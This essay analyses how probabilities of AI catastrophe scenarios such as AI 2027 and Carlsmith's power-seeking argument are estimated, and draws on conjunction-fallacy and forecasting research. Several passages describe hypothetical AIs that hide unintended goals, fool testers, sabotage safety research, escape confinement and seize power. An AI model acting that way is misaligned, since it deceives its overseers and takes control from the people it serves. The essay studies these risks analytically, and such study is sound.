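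Each of those percentages has to be the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance of ten heads in a row is 50%, because every toss lands the same way, but multiplying ten separate chances of 50% gives about 0.1%. The steps in an AI scenario depend on each other less than these tosses do, but an AI that has fooled its testers once is probably more likely to fool them again.

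### Thirty unlikely stories

The low probability of each detailed scenario doesn't make catastrophe improbable. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in thirty ways, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together. A story about any one of them would be 99% likely to be false, but the chance of a catastrophe would be 30%. If the thirty were independent instead, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

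A critic could be right that each of the thirty stories probably won't happen and still not have shown that catastrophe is unlikely. But the 30% total assumes that each pathway has a 1% chance. At 0.01% each, the total would be 0.3%, so a long list of pathways proves little until somebody has estimated how likely they are.

Adding detail divides a pathway into narrower ones. If one of the 1% pathways is equally likely to begin in any month of the year, the version that begins in March has a probability of about 0.08%, and the twelve versions still add up to 1%. Choosing March therefore makes the story less probable without changing the probability of the danger it describes.

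Kokotajlo conceded to jasmi.news that "the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he was referring only to the exact plot of *AI 2027*. He still expects what happens to have a lot in common with what the team described. That broader claim covers many similar futures, so it could well be true even though the exact story is almost certainly false. It is also harder to check, because readers have to decide which similarities count.

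### Which details matter

One way to decide is to ask how much the conclusion would change if a detail were false. Let C be the catastrophe and D the detail:

P(C) = P(D) × P(C given D) + P(not D) × P(C given not D)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether or not JD Vance wins the 2028 election. Then it stays at 20% however unlikely his victory is. Now let D be the claim that advanced AIs have dangerous goals their developers never intended, with a probability of 40%. If catastrophe has a 50% chance when D is true and a 1% chance when it is false, the total is 20.6%. A reader who lowers the probability of D to 10% brings the total down to 5.9%. (All these numbers are invented.)

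Five claims from *AI 2027* sort roughly like this:

| Claim | Does the loss of human control depend on it? | Does the date depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vance wins the 2028 election | no | no |
| OpenBrain's rivals are 3–9 months behind | partly | partly |
| AI makes AI research many times faster | partly | yes |
| The AIs have unintended goals and hide them | yes | very little |
| The AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon | no | no |

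The size of OpenBrain's lead matters mainly to the hopeful ending. With a rival only weeks behind, the company would be under more pressure to keep using Agent-4 and would have less time to rebuild its AI safely. If the leading companies are closer together than Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, the scenario is wrong on that point, but the catastrophe it describes could be more likely.

If the question is whether humans lose control, the bioweapon is only an illustration, because the AIs already hold most of the power by the time it is used. Extinction does require some means of killing everyone, so the bioweapon can be dropped only if another method would work. An illustrative detail stands for a set of alternatives, at least one of which must be possible for the argument to hold.

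### Six premises multiplied together

It is also possible to leave out the illustrative details from the start and estimate only the claims that the conclusion needs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a report that he made public in April 2021 and later revised. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them. He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which roughly means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

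| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
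| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treats the result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident even though nobody found it attractive to use. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

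The premises are much broader than the events in a story, because they allow for one AI or many and for slow or rapid progress. This makes the 5% far more meaningful than the probability of a particular plot. But Carlsmith still felt he was describing "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

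Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the product a lot. If 65% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46% wherever they appear in the table, the product doubles to about 10%. Few people could explain why they chose 40% for a premise instead of 46%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

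### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages tend to get answers that are too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument at length and then disputes it.

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. His example is Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate in 2016. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original view of Trump. But if Trump won the early contests, that would show Silver had underestimated him, so Silver should have given Trump a higher probability of surviving the later stages.

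He also complains that people forget alternative routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. People also like moderate probabilities, which become very small when multiplied. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance and somebody divides it into ten steps, so that each step needs a probability of about 99%. An assessor who is reluctant to go above 90% and gives every step that number will end up with 35%. Adding steps would lower the result further, which gives a sceptic who wants a low number a reason to keep adding them.

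Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He gave the main alternative route, reviving the body directly instead of scanning the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. But he admits that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen. He also says that the many categories for "other" problems in his first attempt together gave a 75% chance of failure.

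Kaufman defends the method by noting that businesses use it all the time. A company predicts its share of buyers much better by estimating what share of website visitors will look at a product, put it in the basket and pay than by guessing the final figure directly. This is good evidence that multiplying stages is sound in itself. It is weaker evidence for AI forecasts, because a business can count how many customers get past each step, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how often a civilisation survives a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

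So the "fallacy" is a list of possible mistakes, and a critic has to show that a particular estimate contains them. Carlsmith knew about the criticism and tried to guard against it by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he had already thought in terms of six premises and says he tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also warns that shortening an argument can hide how many things have to happen. Guessing a single number for the whole catastrophe avoids multiplication, but the guess still depends on the same events.

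In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives the three premises of the short version probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%. Multiplied together, they come to 77%, which he thinks is probably still too low. Carlsmith and Soares multiplied the same premises, so the structure of the argument can't by itself explain why one got 5% and the other 77%. They differ most on the last premise, that AIs seeking power in unintended ways would go on to cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at 20% and Soares at 95%. Soares expects one advanced AI to be able to defeat everyone else by outthinking them, perhaps by designing tiny machines that kill people. Carlsmith expects more resistance from humans and from other AIs. They could usefully debate this without agreeing on how many premises to use.

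### Many routes to disaster

*AI 2027* and Carlsmith's argument both involve AIs that seek power for themselves, but there are several ways this could happen. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, complains that most discussion had focused on one plot, in which researchers build an AI, and it becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. He agrees with critics that such a specific story has too many details, so he lists alternatives for each part of it.

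An AI might not have to escape to cause a catastrophe, for instance. Its owners could release it to make money, because they believed it deserved freedom, or because they were dying and desperate for help. Or it might remain officially confined while a company followed all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent either, if it were good enough at something like biological warfare or manipulating people.

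In one of Sotala's example scenarios, several weak AIs attack humanity even though they expect to fail, because each fears that a stronger AI will act first and leave it with no chance. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In another scenario, which involves no attack, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AIs until they can no longer manage without them.

These alternatives make the catastrophe as a whole more probable than the classic plot, but Sotala doesn't estimate by how much. Many of them are alternatives within a single step. Even if an AI has five ways to get free, the story still requires it to have dangerous goals and enough ability to act on them. If developers could reliably give AIs safe goals, that would block most of the routes at once. A fault tree shows this more clearly than a list because it separates the conditions that every route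 shares from those that differ.

Routes can also affect each other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defends the idea of an accumulative catastrophe, in which several AI risks compound and cascade over time. Sotala suggests that a disaster that killed millions could weaken institutions and make the next AI failure worse. Adding up the routes' separate probabilities would miss this, since each harm raises the chance of the next. It could also count the same catastrophe twice if more than one route was involved.

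### Safety has many routes too

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. It gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model. Soares makes the best-known disjunctive argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He thinks catastrophe is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes because so many things have to go right to avoid it.

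His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups. At least one careful organisation has to have enough time to build a safe AI and use it to protect everyone. Researchers have to notice every deadly technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under enormous pressure, without leaking its technology. Failing at any one of these could cause a disaster.

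This is also a list of stages, but for survival instead of catastrophe, so all of Yudkowsky's warnings apply to it. If there are fifteen conditions and humanity has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it has a 3.5% chance of surviving. But the conditions are probably connected. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity handles AI very competently, in which case it has a 98% chance of meeting each condition, and that otherwise it has a 75.5% chance. The average chance of meeting any one condition is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all fifteen rises to about 16%.

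Soares raises this objection himself. He agrees that the conditions are correlated and that the chance of survival is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. But he thinks that what mainly connects them is humanity's general competence, and he takes the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence that it is low. His answer is coherent, though it makes his conclusion depend heavily on one broad judgement about people, so the fifteen conditions add less to the argument than their number suggests.

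Soares also allows for other routes to safety. A very good technical solution might make international cooperation unnecessary, and scientists might learn to copy human brains into computers before they build a dangerous AI. Commenters on the post proposed others, such as much slower progress, or a frightening accident that leads to a huge effort to prevent the next one. One commenter, titotal, pointed out that Soares also assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a premise.

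Carlsmith gives more weight to people's ability to correct mistakes. He expects that catching an early AI stealing money or seizing infrastructure could lead to new laws, product recalls and even international bans. For example, nuclear accidents contributed to a large drop in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. But he doubts warnings will be enough on their own, because a company might train its AI only to avoid getting caught, and careless developers might carry on anyway.

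Carlsmith's numbers can show both sides of the argument at once. In his three-premise version, there are three ways to avoid this kind of catastrophe:

| Route to safety | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the systems by 2070 | 35% | 35% |
| They can, but safe ones aren't much harder to build | 65% × 65% | 42% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build, but no catastrophe follows | 65% × 35% × 80% | 18% |
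| Total | | about 95% |

Catastrophe is a conjunction here because it requires all three premises to be true, while safety is a disjunction because it requires only one of them to be false. In Soares's list, safety is the conjunction and catastrophe is the disjunction. Whether AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive therefore depends partly on which outcome the author chooses to describe. An author who lists the requirements for only one outcome can easily make that outcome look improbable. An author who lists the requirements for both should check that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

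### Is a single path too smooth?

Surprises can delay the events in a dated scenario more than they can speed them up, which is another problem that multiplying probabilities doesn't reveal. Some readers of *AI 2027* object that its events follow each other too smoothly. A war over Taiwan might interrupt the supply of chips, Congress might pass a strict law, or the head of a leading company might go to prison. A surprise such as a hardware breakthrough could speed things up, but a milestone two years away can arrive at most two years early, whereas a war or a ban could delay it for decades.

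Eli Lifland gave the usual reply, that any particular interruption would be unlikely. Suppose there is an 80% chance of some interruption, divided equally among eight kinds. Each kind has a 10% chance, so the story with no interruption, at 20%, is twice as likely as a story with any particular kind. An author who wants the single most probable version should leave them all out, even though there will probably be an interruption.

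That justifies the plot but not necessarily the date. Lifland gives the example of a 3% monthly chance of a surprise. If a milestone is otherwise 24 months away, each surprise delays it by six months, and the delays don't allow time for further surprises, there is a 48% chance of no delay, a 36% chance of one and a 16% chance of more. The schedule with no delays is the most likely one, but the median forecast is six months later.

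A better reply to the objection is that a measured trend already includes ordinary setbacks. Training compute, for example, kept growing through a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. An author who extends that trend and then adds a delay for ordinary disruption may count that disruption twice. This reply works less well for the later part of *AI 2027*, where AI does most of the research, because no past trend covers that. It also doesn't account for a setback much larger than any in the data, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories.

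An unexpected delay in AGI could affect whether a catastrophe happens, as well as when. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, since researchers would have more time to make it safe.

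## Why do detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are?

Adding an event to a story can't make the whole story more probable, yet people often find the longer version easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems designed to elicit this mistake. They called it the conjunction fallacy, judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone.

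In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

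The participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. To check, the researchers had another 119 students rate how likely each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9, a format that gives no reason for that reading. Still, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. In another version, the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, which reduced the error rate to 57%. The rate was similar when people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, with 56% choosing the worse bet.

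Training in statistics helped, but mainly when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements. But 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science ranked the same statements the wrong way round when they appeared in a list of eight. Someone reading a long scenario has even less help, because there is no shorter version with the same ending to compare it with.

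### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend diplomatic relations that year.

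| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Short version | Version with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (after an invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a dramatic rise in oil prices) |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | students | 2.2% | 3.1% (after an earthquake in California) |

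The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high guesses affect less than they affect an ordinary average. In the first row, the mean estimate for the more detailed event was more than three times the estimate for the simpler event that includes it.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so the forecasters who read the short version had no reason to take it to mean a break in relations without an invasion. The post then asks readers to count the details that their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

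The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The first group may not have thought of Poland. If an invasion was the most likely way for relations to collapse, the second group's figure could have been closer to the truth, and the first group's should have been at least as high. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which average was more accurate, since even an event with a probability of 0.47% would almost never happen.

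Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 1%, then reads a detailed scenario of one and thinks it has a 3% chance of coming true by then. She has to change one of the numbers, because a specific catastrophe can't be more likely than catastrophe in general. She could decide that the story is less likely than it feels, or that she had overlooked a real danger and the general risk is at least 3%. Either change would satisfy this conjunction rule, but people who cite the conjunction fallacy against a scenario often assume that the rule requires the first.

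### Why a cause makes an outcome more believable

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake partly to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how well something fits a mental picture. They asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each category, and 85% ranked feminist bank teller above bank teller. That ranking is reasonable for resemblance, but people asked about probability gave almost the same one. When the researchers removed the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone answered correctly.

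A story can also seem probable because its parts explain each other. In one problem, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the age described a different man, so it no longer helped to explain the heart attack. The error rate fell to 29%, although the number of details was the same.

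Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A break in relations would have seemed quite possible after a Soviet invasion of Poland, and it was easy to underweight how unlikely the invasion was. Readers of *AI 2027* could make a similar mistake when they reach the point where the AIs release their bioweapon. The killing may seem likely if both governments already trust a misaligned superintelligence, but that is the probability of the last step, not of the whole sequence.

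Some details make a scenario seem more likely than others do. In another problem, students ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach about a secretive businessman under investigation. On average, they ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" lower than the same statement with a motive added, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't immediately occur to people. A good discovery in a scenario has the same qualities. JD Vance's election adds little to the case for an AI takeover because it doesn't help explain one. An AI sabotaging safety research to protect its goals explains a great deal, so that detail could persuade readers even if it were unlikely.

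### Imagining an event and listing its parts

Tversky and Kahneman also describe availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked students to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group's median estimate for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter was 4.7, even though these include all the "-ing" words.

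Imagining an event can make it come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no additional difference.

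*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) summarises more examples, which Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The cable result is weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because thinking about the benefits of a service may simply make people want it.

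This can affect writers as well as readers. If a short exercise can change what students expect from an election, half a year spent imagining an AI takeover might change what a team of forecasters expects. The forecasters also learn a lot in that time, so a rise in their estimates could come from better information, familiarity with the story, or both, and they may not be able to tell which.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a broader account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same thing, but the second reminds people of causes they might have forgotten and makes the ones they remember more prominent. The theory therefore predicts that listing an event's components, which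 psychologists call unpacking, will raise its judged probability, and the paper's experiments confirmed this. When people judge the components separately, the probabilities also tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole event.

Conversely, unpacking the ways an event could fail to happen lowers its judged probability. A report that describes twenty routes to an AI catastrophe and then mentions that "things may also go well" could make the danger look larger than one that gives both outcomes equal space. A critic could make it look smaller by listing twenty ways in which developers, governments or other AIs might stop a dangerous system, and neither report would need to contain a false statement.

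### Political experts and too many futures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades collecting predictions from political experts, found something similar when he gave experts scenarios to work through. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises on the futures of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Experts considered increasingly specific ways events might develop and estimated how likely they were. Because the outcomes excluded each other, the probabilities should have added up to no more than one, but after the exercises they often added up to more.

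Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more comfortable with doubt. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them more. A hedgehog who is sure that Quebec will stay in Canada can dismiss a story in which it leaves, while a fox can see how that and several other outcomes might happen, and gives some extra probability to each.

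This complicates the usual advice to keep an open mind about strange futures. A policymaker who imagines both an AI takeover and a long plateau may well understand each better than a colleague who rejects both. But if Tetlock's result carries over to AI, she may also need more help making her probabilities consistent with one another.

### When detail makes an event seem less likely

The conjunction fallacy depends a good deal on how researchers ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman showed this themselves with a health survey. They asked students what percentage of men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Small changes to the question had a large effect:

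| Wording | Students who gave the second group a higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Counting actual men seems to help people see that one group lies inside the other. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further, arguing that asking questions in terms of frequencies could make many of these biases disappear. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the dispute, which peaked in 1996. He sympathizes with Gigerenzer's way of thinking, but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings.

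Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle part of the argument in a joint project published in 2001. Hertwig had claimed that frequency wording eliminates conjunction effects, and Kahneman disagreed. With Mellers as arbiter, they ran experiments that both sides had accepted as fair tests. The effect survived in some versions of the Linda problem and disappeared in others, and Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what this meant. Frequency wording seems to reduce the error without reliably removing it.

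Critics have also suggested that people take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". That may explain part of the Linda result, but Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in an experiment that didn't use the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered students $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in twenty rolls. About 65% of those playing for real money chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it contains the shorter one, so whenever it turns up, the shorter one does too.

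Listing components can also make an event seem less likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease. The atypical examples may lead people to think of a narrower category, even though "any other disease" covers the rest. Support theory in its existing form couldn't account for this. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also found conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities added up to less than one.

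An unconvincing story might make readers underrate the general danger. Sherman and colleagues found that trying to imagine a disease could raise its perceived likelihood if people pictured it easily, but lower it if they had trouble. A reader who finds the molecular machines in Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story absurd could easily become less worried about AI in general, even though the argument for a takeover doesn't require those machines. The experiments on diseases can't tell us how often readers react this way.

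Attaching a number to each pathway may do more harm to a warning than an odd example does. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea that caused it. A second group read about seven kinds, and a third also learned the probability of infection from each kind, such as 8%. All the participants then marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100:

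| What participants read, in addition to the 58% total | Average score |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, with a probability for each | 48 |

The second result is what support theory predicts. Karmarkar and Kupor think the third group came closer to averaging the small probabilities than to adding them. In another experiment, people thought a medicine was less likely to cause headaches if it could do so by two mechanisms, with probabilities of 70% and 0.001%, than if it could do so only by the first, even though the second mechanism made headaches very slightly more likely. People also underrated a benefit when they saw it broken down in this way.

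For AI, this matters most to people who think catastrophe could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Readers who see thirty pathways listed at 1% each may come away less worried than readers who see only the 30% total. If the author instead describes the pathways vividly and leaves out the numbers, readers may come away more worried. The argument is the same in both cases, and neither reaction is a good guide to the risk.

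### Governments and "futurethink"

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper from the Brookings Institution think tank, applies this research to policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, a practice it calls "futurethink". Governments turned to futurethink partly because estimating probabilities had failed them. Officials who round a small probability down to zero don't prepare for the event. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but considered such a plot highly unlikely.

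The alternative is what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which means focusing on how bad an event would be and setting aside its probability. Montgomery and Nelson think this can work well. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that American hospitals couldn't take in a sudden wave of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those lessons would be useful in many epidemics, however unlikely the attack was.

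Officials still think about likelihood when a scenario leaves it out. Montgomery and Nelson warn that frightening scenarios encourage people to treat a possible event as a probable one, and that the more detailed and vivid an AI scenario is, the more likely it will seem. Their example of the damage comes from nuclear planning in Herman Kahn's time. About 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to begin. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

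Their claim about detailed AI scenarios rests on the 1983 experiments, and they didn't test it on AI. None of the experiments described above used an AI catastrophe scenario. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments did use headlines about AI catastrophe, but they compared different messages rather than shorter and longer accounts of the same future. Researchers could easily run the Istanbul experiment on AI, with one group estimating the chance that humans permanently lose control by 2040 and another estimating the chance that this happens after an AI sabotages its developers' safety research. The result might not match the original, because an AI takeover strikes many people as much stranger than an invasion of Poland did in 1982.

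Montgomery and Nelson also want scenarios to change as little about the world as possible. They would avoid plots that need heroic assumptions, such as machine learning methods that don't yet exist or armies that adopt AI without the usual delays. The restriction on military adoption is sensible, since governments do buy equipment slowly. Excluding new methods is harder to defend, because researchers regularly invent them. It would keep out some fantasies, but it would also push writers back towards assuming that the future will resemble the present, a habit that scenarios are supposed to correct.

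### What readers and writers can do

Montgomery and Nelson advise governments to commission a diverse set of scenarios, but they admit that people given several may still fixate on one. Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake and believed too many. One check is whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios add up to no more than 100%. If a reader gives four such scenarios 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, the total is 130%, so at least one figure is too high. Scaling them down to total 100% gives roughly 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%, but leaves nothing for a future that nobody wrote about. If she first sets aside 40% for "none of these" and scales the four to fit the remaining 60%, the most convincing scenario falls to about 18%.

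Writing down a probability for the general outcome before reading the story would also help. A reader whose estimate then rises from 2% to 8% can ask what caused the change. She has a reason to revise her estimate if she learned of a route to the outcome that she had missed, but probably not if she learned only what the catastrophe might look like. The drawback is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first number. A hasty 2% could hold down her estimate even after she reads good evidence, so she should treat it as a record of what she thought, not a position to defend.

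The health survey suggests a more direct remedy: estimate the probability of the cause before judging the cause and effect together. In the case of Poland, a forecaster would first estimate how likely an invasion was. Someone reading *AI 2027* could do this at each major turn, although estimating many steps separately may make the overall probability too low, as Yudkowsky warned. Thinking in frequencies may also help. Asking "In how many of 1,000 possible futures does this happen?" at least reminds readers that catastrophes with a particular plot are a subset of all catastrophes. But the improvement could be smaller than in the health survey, because the students there were counting ordinary men of a kind they had met, and nobody has observed a sample of possible futures.

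Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping writers and raters apart, but a story can still sway raters who didn't write it. The forecasters in Istanbul hadn't written the scenario about Poland, yet a single added clause affected them. It might be better to give the story to only some of the raters and ask the rest about the general outcome. If the first group thought the story more likely than the second group thought the outcome, the organisers would know that somebody had made a mistake. Both groups could then discuss whether the story had revealed a neglected danger or had merely been persuasive.

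In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting questions. Planners would write several possible futures, identify early developments that would suggest which one was unfolding, and ask forecasters how likely each development was. The forecasts would give planners a reason to take one scenario more seriously than another, and writing the scenarios would also raise questions that forecasters might not think to ask.

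Its value depends on choosing developments that distinguish between futures. Suppose a planner gives a scenario a 5% chance, and an early event in it has a 60% chance of happening if the scenario is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the scenario's probability rises to about 14%:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.14

If the event had a 50% chance even when the scenario was wrong, seeing it would raise the scenario's probability only to about 6%. A new data centre opening on schedule would probably be such an event, because it would happen in many futures that have nothing else in common. Evidence that a leading AI had hidden its goals from its developers would better distinguish between those futures, although a company might be slow to publish it.

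Writers should still include detail in their scenarios because, as Tversky and Kahneman note, a forecast has to be informative as well as likely to be true. A prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9% can be more useful than one that puts it between 3% and 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be correct. A writer can state the broader claim next to the detailed story and give a separate probability for each. For example, she might give a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI by 2040 and less than a 0.1% chance that it happens in the way she has described. Readers could then compare the story with the broader claim. The people judging Linda needed that kind of comparison, and the forecasters in Istanbul weren't given one.

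## How well have published scenarios matched events?

Nobody can grade a scenario until some of its dates have passed. Its claims must be fixed in advance so that the author can't adjust them afterwards, and the grader needs a rule for predictions that come partly true. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. Whether that prediction counts as correct depends on whether he meant that the restrictions would come by 2026 or in 2024 specifically.

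A prediction also has to beat the baseline of what an informed person would have expected anyway. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has a document that sets out how its models should behave. Companies already had such documents when the scenario was published, and its authors admit that this was an easy prediction.

The hardest problem is that people remember accurate scenarios and forget the others. Suppose 100 people each write one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking prophetic through luck. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them will, and that is the one people will still be reading five years later. *2025 in AI predictions* is a useful corrective because it includes failures. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the list grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would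 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and none did. (A 60% forecast should fail two times in five, though, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.)

### The 2021 essay

Most stories are written backwards from an ending, as Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, complained. He wrote his forwards, which lets a grader take it one year at a time. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) does this for the first three years:

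| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Kokotajlo was completely right on 54% of the predictions. His score rises to 67% if partly correct predictions count for half a point, and to 80% if they count for a full point. The share of completely correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect of a forecast that builds each year on the one before. The evaluation lists totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong predictions, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

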